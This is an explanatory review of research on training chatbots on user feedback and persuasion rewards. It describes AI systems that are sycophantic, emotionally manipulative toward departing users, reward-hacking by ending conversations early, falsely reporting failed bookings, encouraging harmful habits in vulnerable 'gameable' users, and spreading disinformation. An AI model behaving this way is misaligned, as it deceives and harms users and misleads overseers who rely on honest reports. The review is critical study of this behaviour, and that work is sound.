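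Jiang and colleagues describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. That assumes the extra clicks led to purchases about as often as other clicks. A sofa ad that omits the price might get more clicks than one that states it, because people who can't afford the sofa click to find out what it costs.

### Hearts in a chatbot

An open-ended chat has no obvious equivalent of a click on an ad. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart reaction that people can add to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies get one.

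They chose hearts partly because users who give them tend to return. People who hearted a 10-percentage-point larger share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. The link was weaker for thumbs-up ratings, at 5%. People who already like the chatbot probably give more hearts and come back more, so the correlation doesn't show that getting more hearts would make users return.

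The researchers trained a reward model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, to predict the probability that a reply would get a heart. A model that always predicted no heart would be right 99.9% of the time, so they raised the share of hearted replies to 10% of the million training examples. They then checked the reward model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly on hearts. Its average scores for their replies to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often real users gave hearts.

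The reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely give a refusal a heart reaction. It was also poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

For this reason, the team combined it with two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, trained on the judgements of expert annotators. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The 70-billion-parameter chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one. The team trained three versions with different weights on hearts and gave each to a random group of users, who sent at least a million prompts per version.

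| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is a rise from about 1,000 hearts per million replies to about 1,280. The 9.7% gain is less certain. Its plausible range starts at 0.7%, and that range is too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person can send many.

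In Han and colleagues' experiments, the version of the model that increased hearts by 28% had a helpfulness score 16% lower. Both versions trained on hearts also scored lower on safety, by similar amounts. These results don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that hearts rose by up to 28% while the model remained helpful and safe.

The clearest change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks in replies. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

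The models also learned to say goodbye, because people often use a heart to close a pleasant conversation. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. The version with the highest weight on hearts began to end conversations for no reason, with lines such as "bye, sending love!" In one example, a model trained on hearts answered a greeting by saying it had been nice to chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without them.

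This reward hacking works against the company's interest, because a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye earns hearts but may shorten conversations. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. A goodbye would then earn a reward when the user is leaving, but not in reply to "hello".

### Time spent on Chai

An older system used engagement as the reward. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research tried to keep people talking to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The chatbot was GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and is very small by current standards. The company had fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary conversation data made it bland.

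The researchers labelled replies automatically from what users did next. For one kind of label, they counted a reply as engaging if the user kept writing; for another, if the user didn't press a button to get a different reply. They trained small reward models on these labels, then used the models for best-of-N selection, choosing the highest-scoring of four drafts for each message.

The most informative test ran for 30 days, with a separate group of new users for each reward model and a control group without one. The table shows the changes relative to the control group.

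| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Users who came back on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 out of 100 users would normally come back on day 30, a 30.3% increase means 13 do. The margin of error on each retention figure is about 4.5 percentage points.

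The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Asking for a different reply is a sign of dissatisfaction, and avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more for retention than lengthening conversations. The company's experiments with star ratings are consistent with this. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least two stars out of four lengthened conversations by 8.7%, while one that predicted the full four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, which could be chance. An owner who treats session length and return visits as the same measure of engagement could therefore train for the wrong one.

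Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold increase in the reward model's size added about 5. Drafting 16 replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but the company stayed with four. Drafting 16 took four times as much computation, and each extra second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%.

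The abstract reports that conversations became up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in the detailed results is about 54%, which came from combining the reward model with a better chatbot. The paper also has the letter X in place of some numbers. The finding that a small reward model can raise retention is probably sound, since the 30.3% gain is several times its margin of error, but the exact sizes of the gains are less reliable and may not apply to current models.

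### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

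OpenAI trains its models with many reward signals at once, including signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a new signal can reduce the influence of an old one without anyone deciding to reduce it. In Meta's experiment, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 in all three versions, but its share of the total weight fell from 70% to 54% when the weight on hearts rose from 0 to 0.3.

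It is less clear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no results for a version trained without the thumbs data. User ratings are a plausible cause, but the evidence is weaker than in Meta's case, where the team varied only the weight on hearts.

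The failure of the tests is better documented. The model did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results than to the testers' impressions, and launched the model.

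A larger A/B test with the same measures would probably not have helped, because the test checked whether users liked the replies, and training had already rewarded replies that users liked. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the company had enough evidence of a problem to intervene, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Changing a system prompt is much faster than changing a model, but OpenAI didn't rely on the prompt alone to reverse the effects of training.

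### What sycophantic models do to users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in 11 leading models of the time. The study used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post chosen, the forum's readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

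The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. People who talked to the affirming model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies about 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

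That experiment had no neutral model, as the researchers acknowledge, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving model making people more apologetic rather than the sycophantic one making them less so. A neutral comparison would also have been hard to interpret, because the researchers had found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did use a neutral model, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment, 1,099 people talked to an AI about a conflict with another person. Compared with the neutral model, a single conversation with the sycophantic one did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two studies don't contradict each other, because blaming someone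 else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, but this result is a reason to doubt that sycophancy caused the whole effect in the earlier experiment.

The main experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the AI groups talked about personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model. By most measures the sycophantic model did little lasting harm. It didn't reduce the time people spent with others or make them less open to being wrong. But people who used it rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who used the neutral model. They were also almost as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family, and the gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group.

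These effects are small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure. Three weeks is also short compared with how long people use these products. The results still matter for training because they show a downside that ratings of the chatbot would not reveal. People consistently found the sycophantic model more helpful and felt better after talking to it.

In another experiment, 500 people had short conversations with all three models, without labels, and chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic model 54.6% of the time, compared with a third if the choices had been evenly split. People who chose it mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging model were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. A company that trained a model on such choices would mainly be training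 it to make users feel understood.

### When users say goodbye

Companion apps offer AI friends and partners, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps do when someone tries to leave. In three sets of chat records, people said goodbye in 11% to 23% of conversations, and more often in long conversations. An app could therefore detect many departures before they happen.

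The researchers tested six popular companion apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply was emotionally manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty or hinted at something they would miss by leaving.

| App | Manipulative answers to a goodbye |
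|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%, although the paper's abstract gives 43%. Flourish, the only app without paid extras, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried ads as well as selling extras, but Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, so advertising alone doesn't explain the differences.

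De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some companies actively exploit the moment when users say goodbye. But the test measures only how often the behaviour occurs, not its cause. A company could have written it into a system prompt, or the character could be imitating clingy partners in its training data.

Training for engagement could also teach a chatbot to discourage users from leaving, without anyone intending it. Under Chai's simplest label from 2023, a reply counted as engaging only if the user wrote again. A polite farewell is usually the last message in a conversation, so it would count as a failure, while a reply that prompted even an annoyed "I have to go" would count as a success. Training on Meta's heart reactions had the opposite effect, because users reward a pleasant goodbye.

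To measure the effect on people, the researchers built their own companion and had 1,161 adults talk to it for 15 minutes. Everyone then had to send a goodbye, after which they could leave or continue. The companion replied to the goodbye with either a neutral message or one of five manipulative ones. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

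| Companion's answer | Messages sent after the goodbye | Seconds spent after the goodbye | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (described in text) | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
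| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) and other summaries report that engagement after a goodbye rose by up to 14 times. That figure is based on the number of messages, which was almost zero to begin with. The most effective message kept people for about 80 seconds longer.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message. Anger helped explain why people answered the other messages, often just to object. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed, even when the companion begged. About three-quarters of the people who wrote back after a manipulative message repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely.

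Guilt may matter more outside the experiment. The participants had known the companion for 15 minutes, and someone who has talked to the same character every evening for a year might find it much harder to ignore its pleas. In a further experiment, the curiosity message worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, but a ten-minute difference is little evidence about long relationships.

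The curiosity message looks ideal to a company that tracks engagement and cancellations, because it kept people longest and didn't make them any more likely to say they would quit. The company could learn from its own data to avoid begging and grabbing, which would eventually lose it customers, but that data would give it no reason to drop the curiosity message.

### What companies plan to train on

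After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give more weight to the impressions of people who try a model before launch, and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. The promise to block launches is the most important because it addresses the decision that failed in April 2025, but keeping it depends on the company's willingness to hold back a model that its users like. OpenAI did not promise to stop training on user feedback, which it described as often useful.

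Han and colleagues at Meta want to go further with behavioural signals, and name retention, engagement and trust as future targets for training. They warn that retention is hard to predict, because it happens long after a reply and may have little to do with it. Someone might stop using a chatbot because of one bad answer, a new job or a better competitor, and the data look the same in each case.

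Irvine and colleagues at Chai wrote in 2023 that companies often ultimately want to improve retention. They planned to repeatedly retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn on the newest conversations. This would keep the reward model up to date, but each round would also learn from users who had stayed through the previous one, and people who had left because they disliked the chatbot would give no further feedback.

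Advertising in a general-purpose assistant would add another training signal. If an assistant recommends a sofa and the seller pays for clicks, the company running the assistant gets the same kind of record that Meta used to train AdLlama, but for replies that people may take as advice. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that such advice can influence people even without training on clicks. To keep the assistant's advice independent of advertisers, the company would have to exclude from the reward both those clicks and broader measures that reflect them, such as revenue per user.

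## Training against simulated people

Meta could train on clicks because millions of people were already looking at its ads. A new campaign or a small shop has no such click data, and reinforcement learning needs thousands of conversations. Many researchers therefore replace the person with a second language model. They call the persuading model the "sender" and its conversation partner, whether a person or a model, the "receiver".

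Training a model on conversations with real people is slow and costs money. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports paying people $2.50 for a short conversation with an AI persuader, which typically took about nine minutes. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used 3,840 simulated conversations to train its best model. At $2.50 each, the same number of conversations with people would have cost $9,600. A company could afford that once, but developers usually repeat the training many times with different settings. The model also learns from one batch of conversations at a time, so each group of 64 people would have to finish before the next group could start.

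Developers can also reset a simulated receiver. The sofa shop's model can try four different openings on the same simulated customer, who won't remember the earlier ones as a real customer would.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow asked whether a sender can gain by choosing what information to give a receiver, even if the receiver is perfectly rational and knows the sender's motives. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief according to how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true and if it were false.

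In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the judge wants the right verdict. Both initially put the chance of guilt at 30%, and the judge convicts if their estimate reaches 50%. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the full result honestly.

The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30 defendants out of 100 if the investigation is perfectly accurate. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones.

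| Result | Guilty defendants | Innocent defendants | Chance of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convict |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquit |

The judge now convicts 60 defendants out of 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and how the prosecutor designed the investigation. No other design would produce more convictions, because her beliefs after the investigation must average out to her starting belief (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). The highest possible conviction rate is therefore the starting belief divided by the threshold for conviction, or 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

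Only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation. If the judge had acquitted everyone, she would have been right 70 times out of 100. With the investigation she is still right only 70 times, with 40 correct acquittals and 30 correct convictions.

The sofa shop could design a quiz in the same way. The quiz would recommend a sofa to everyone it suits, and to as many other people as possible before the recommendation stopped being worth following. The shop could even publish the rules. But the theory assumes that the sender reports results honestly, and nothing forces a language model to do that.

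### One round of training

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, turned this theory into a training method. One round has four steps:

1. The sender gets a claim and writes an argument for it.
2. The receiver, a model whose weights stay fixed, reads the argument and rates its support for the claim from 1 to 7.
3. The change in the rating becomes the sender's reward.
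4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the sender's weights.

For the last step they tried PPO, which Meta used for its ads, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO normally trains an extra model to estimate how much reward to expect. With GRPO, the sender makes several attempts at the same case, and the algorithm compares each one with the group's average:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

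Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, sd is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and A_i is the attempt's advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose four sofa pitches move the same simulated customer by 0, 0, 1 and 3 points. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the advantages are −0.82, −0.82, 0 and 1.63. The pitch that gained one point has an advantage of zero because it was only average for this customer. If all four had gained the same amount, the sender would have learned nothing from them.

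Cheng and You trained a small Llama model with 3 billion weights on about 2,700 claims, many of them from online debates. The table shows how far each sender moved three receivers, on average, in three-round conversations. Training used only Llama as the receiver.

| Sender | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Mistral, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Llama, before training | 0.21 | 1.34 | 0.80 |
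| Small Llama, after PPO | 0.38 | 1.67 | 0.86 |
| Small Llama, after GRPO | 0.38 | 1.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without this training | 1.27 | 1.81 | 1.06 |

Against the Llama receiver, training nearly doubled the small model's effect. The trained model came close to an untrained Llama with 70 billion weights, which scored 0.44, but had less than a third of the effect of DeepSeek-R1, a leading model of the time. With a single message instead of three rounds, the trained sender gained only 0.03 points.

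The choice of receiver mattered more than the training. Before training, the small model moved Mistral more than six times as far as it moved Llama. A score from one simulated receiver is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive a sender is in general.

Cheng and You also asked 45 people to read 149 of the conversations in which DeepSeek-R1 was the sender. The readers thought the receiver had changed its view in a reasonable direction in 77% of first rounds and 85% of third rounds. They judged whether the reactions looked plausible, and nobody tried to persuade them. The receiver's prompt told it that the sender uses information objectively, so the sender could persuade it with invented evidence.

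### Finding the message that worked

A reward at the end of a long conversation doesn't show which message helped. A customer may buy a sofa because of the chatbot's third reply and despite its fifth, but a reward for the sale makes both replies more likely. One solution is to measure the receiver's attitude after every turn, as *ToMAP* (2025) did when training a sender with PPO.

Liu and colleagues proposed a way to do this that doesn't require the receiver to state its attitude in the conversation. They built simulated people with hidden reasons for resisting. In one scenario, a hospital manager has to persuade a doctor to give up a treatment protocol he helped develop. The manager's strongest real argument is that the hospital needs the change to pass an inspection, but the doctor's hidden instructions make him resist anything that sounds administrative.

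After each of the receiver's replies, the program copies the conversation and puts three yes/no questions to the copy. They ask whether the sender has understood the receiver's worries, whether the sender is persuasive and whether the receiver feels more open to the proposal. For each question, the program subtracts the model's probability of answering "no" from its probability of answering "yes". It averages the three results into a belief score B between −1 and 1, then deletes the copy. The reward for turn t is

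(B_t − B_(t−1)) / 2

If B rises from −0.6 to 0.2, the sender earns 0.4. Over a whole conversation, these rewards add up to half the difference between the last score and the first, so the sender can't earn more by annoying the receiver and then making up for it.

The sender also gets a final reward of 3 for full agreement, 1 for conditional agreement, −1 for no decision and −3 for a refusal. Another model adds or subtracts up to 2 points depending on the quality of the sender's strategy. Liu and colleagues trained a sender with 4 billion weights on different combinations of these rewards, using GRPO with four attempts per scenario, and tested each version on 120 new scenarios.

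| Reward during training | Full agreement |
|---|---|
| Final decision only | 24.2% |
| Final decision and strategy score | 35.8% |
| Belief signal only | 19.2% |
| All three, belief signal at half weight | 52.5% |
| All three, belief signal at full weight | 30.0% |

The best version mostly won over receivers who would otherwise have stayed undecided, and refusals did not become rarer. With too much weight on the belief signal, receivers felt just as positive but far fewer agreed, so the sender can end up optimising the signal instead of the real goal, as with any other proxy. The comparison between half and full weight uses one training run for each, and a repeat might give a smaller difference.

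The trained sender asked an open question in about 80% of its first messages, then moved on to concrete plans. Liu and colleagues write that it learned this without explicit instruction, but its prompt included the instruction to "diagnose first", the strategy score rewarded such questions, and the hidden profiles made asking useful. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on British politics, the prompt to ask and listen first was the least effective with real people. The task was different, but this result is a reason to doubt that the learned strategy would work as well outside the simulation.

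### Penalising a change of mind

People sometimes agree to donate and then give nothing. Zeng and colleagues, whose fundraising agent estimates the donor's personality, therefore included later changes of mind in its reward:

reward = 0.4 × agreement + 0.4 × donation − 0.2 × change of mind

If each part of the reward ran from 0 to 1, the agent would earn 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 when a donor agreed to give and then gave nothing, but 0 when a donor honestly refused. The agent would therefore still gain more from an empty promise than from a refusal. A penalty weight above 0.4 would reverse that order.

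The agent learns to estimate the long-run reward of each strategy and picks the one with the highest estimate, rather than using GRPO. Zeng and colleagues report that the penalty reduced changes of mind and slightly increased donations. However, three small models predicted the rewards from the text of simulated conversations. On real conversations, these models explained only 1.5% of the variation in agreement, 15.5% in donations and 6.3% in changes of mind. An agent trained on such weak predictions could increase its predicted rewards without raising more money.

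### Simulated and real receivers compared

Cheng and You, Liu and colleagues, and Zeng and colleagues all tested their trained senders on simulated receivers. To test directly whether the training works on real people, researchers could randomly assign them to talk to the sender as it was before or after training. Without such a test, the best evidence comes from studies that compare how simulated and real people react to the same messages.

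*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one marked reply and one unmarked. Each model played the original poster and judged every reply separately. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Some errors are probably unavoidable, since another person wouldn't always predict the poster's reaction either.

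The models' errors also followed a pattern. Replies that brought in new material were more likely to persuade people, but the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. They gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A sender trained against them could learn a style that works better on the models than on people.

The models agreed with each other considerably more than with people. This weakens a reassuring result from Cheng and You, and from Liu and colleagues, that trained senders also did well against models they had not practised on. Those senders may have learned something that persuades language models in general.

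Simulated customers can also be too interested. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied real sales chats between an AI agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service. Chen gave a model the conversation up to a certain point, had it write the parent's next message and compared that message with the real one. Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked how much the service cost.

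The difference was largest after a sales pitch, when 45% of real parents and 75% of simulated ones seemed to be considering the purchase. A sender trained on the simulated reactions would probably learn to pitch too often. The size of the gap may differ for other products, such as sofas, because the data come from one unusual service and another language model classified the messages.

Telling the simulator that it could lose interest almost removed the average error. It still seemed too keen compared with parents who didn't buy, and now seemed too reluctant compared with those who did. Even a perfect simulator would show this pattern, though Chen treats it as a remaining failure. Suppose that at some point in a chat half of all customers say they are busy and half ask the price, and that most of those who say they are busy never buy. A simulator that gives each reply half the time is right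 overall, but it will look too keen next to the non-buyers and too reluctant next to the buyers, because it isn't told whether the customer it is playing will buy. The instruction may therefore have helped more than Chen concludes.

### Receivers that reason imperfectly

Another way to make receivers more realistic is to build in known human errors. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, used several equations from psychology and economics, including one by the economist David Grether:

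odds after = (strength of evidence)^β × (odds before)^α

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. When α and β both equal 1, updating follows Bayes' rule. Someone with a β below 1 reacts too little to evidence, and someone with an α below 1 gives too little weight to their prior beliefs.

A strategy designed for a perfect reasoner can fail if the real person makes a small error. In the prosecutor's example, the odds of guilt start at 3 to 7, and a result that points to guilt multiplies them by 7/3, which brings the judge to exactly 50%, just enough to convict. If her β is 0.8, she underweights the result, reaches only 46% and acquits, so the prosecutor gets no convictions instead of 60. A prosecutor who knew about her caution could use a slightly more accurate investigation and still win 54.

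Cheng and colleagues trained small models to follow such equations, which cut their average error by 26.5% when they played receivers with more extreme values of α, β and similar settings than in training. This error measures how closely the models followed the equations, not how well they imitated people. Senders that practised against a mixture of reasoners changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than senders that had practised only against perfect ones, even when the receiver was GPT-5-mini. Stronger models matched real judges' verdicts from London's historic Old Bailey court better when they followed a fitted equation than when they just played a judge, but the researchers had fitted the equation to those judges' own verdicts.

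The sofa shop could likewise simulate a mix of cautious, impulsive and uninterested customers. It would still need an A/B test with real customers, because a wider range helps only if it includes people like those who visit the shop.

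## Why rewards for influence teach deception, and what reduces it

Cheng and You rewarded their small Llama model for each point it added to the simulated receiver's rating. An invented statistic that raised the rating by two points earned as much as a real one with the same effect. Any reward based only on clicks, sales or changes of opinion has the same problem, because it doesn't depend on how the model achieved the outcome.

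Suppose the sofa shop trains its chatbot on sales alone, with a reward of 1 for each sale. Out of every 100 customers who get an honest description, 10 buy. If they are also told, falsely, that the price goes up tomorrow, 12 buy. The false line earns an average reward of 0.12 instead of 0.10, so reinforcement learning makes it more common. This can happen without anyone asking for deception or the chatbot planning it, as long as the chatbot produces the false line by chance often enough for the difference in reward to affect training. If the lie sold no extra sofas, training would not favour it, so whether the chatbot learns to deceive depends largely on how customers in training respond to lies.

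### What the evaluator can't see

If the owner asked customers to rate the chatbot instead, they could mark it down only for the lies they noticed. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. A user who sees no error can't tell whether the installation worked. If users tend to assume it did, they rate the assistant higher for hiding a failure than for reporting it.

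In symbols, training on ratings maximises

J_obs(π) = J(π) + Δ(π)

where J(π) is how good the behaviour of the model π really is on average, J_obs(π) is how good it looks to the people rating it, and Δ(π) is their average error. Suppose one chatbot gives service worth 6 out of 10 and customers rate it 6. Another gives service worth 4 but hides delivery problems, so customers rate it 7. The second has an error of 3, which more than covers the 2 points it lost in quality, and training on ratings selects it. A worse model can only win in this way if people overrate it by at least as much as it is worse.

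Lang and colleagues prove that if training on such feedback settles on a model that isn't the best, the model must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Deceptive inflation means looking better than it is. Overjustification means doing the task less well in order to make a good impression, for example by filling a log with detail that nobody needs. The proof assumes unlimited feedback and people whose ratings follow consistently from what they believe. Real conditions are less favourable, so real ratings will probably cause at least as much trouble.

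### Finding the users who reward harm

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model is trained on its users' approval. They started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had already had safety training. A second language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model to reply more like the first group and less like the second, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

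| Situation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user with a harmful habit, such as gambling, talks to a therapy chatbot | Support for the habit | To encourage it |
| A user wants to book something, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the failure | To say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of it |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
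| A user asks about a political topic | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The model behaved well in nearly all of these situations at first, and harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training.

Few people would give high ratings to replies that encouraged their addiction, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment but made only a minority of users "gameable", meaning that they rated harmful replies highly. When 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving the rest sensible advice.

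Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and encouragement raises their ratings by 4 points and lowers everyone else's by 4. Encouraging everyone would change the average rating by 0.02 × 4 − 0.98 × 4 = −3.84 points, while encouraging only the gameable users would raise it by 0.08 points. That gain is tiny, but nothing in the reward counteracts it.

The model could easily recognise these users because notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues therefore tried less obvious clues. In one test, the two kinds of user differed only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage the ones who liked red. In another, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model had to use the rest of the conversation to tell them apart. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. Half the users in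 these tests were gameable, however, so it's unclear whether a model could find a 2% minority from such faint clues.

Public safety tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the change. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same on them as it had before training. These tests don't include the users who trigger the harmful replies, and averaging over all users would also hide the problem.

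The researchers chose the 2% figure rather than estimating how many real people would reward harmful advice. They also admit that some situations are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that fails every time. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a vulnerable minority, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in real products.

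### Competing for simulated customers and voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied a milder pressure, in which two messages compete for the same audience. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, to write sales pitches for electronics, statements for election candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each time, the model wrote two versions and 20 simulated people picked the one they preferred. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the winners. In a second variant, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of both versions.

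The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. For elections, it gives a 4.9% gain in votes alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. For social media, it gives a 7.5% rise in engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The 6.3% means that simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's in 56.3% of contests, where a tie would be 50%. Every customer had to buy one of the two products. The 14.0% comes from the text-feedback variant, while the 6.3% comes from the simpler one. The election figures also combine results from different models. The next table pairs each gain with the change in misconduct for the same model, using text feedback throughout.

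| Task and type of misconduct | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with misconduct, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
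| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in a set of 1,024. This is very weak evidence, because GPT-4o checked the pitches three times and twice found the same rate before and after training. Qwen's social media posts are stronger evidence. The share with figures that were not in the news article nearly tripled, and one post about a bombing changed the death toll from 78 to 80. Yet Llama's posts became more accurate with the same training.

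Misconduct rose in most of the comparisons even though the instructions had told the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. The results also depended on the audience. The first set of simulated people had short fictional biographies, including one for Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced these with profiles of age, sex, education, income and place of residence, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but election disinformation didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

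They also showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. That is close to the result with simulated customers, so the gain in appeal was probably real. But they didn't test whether the pitches people preferred were the misleading ones.

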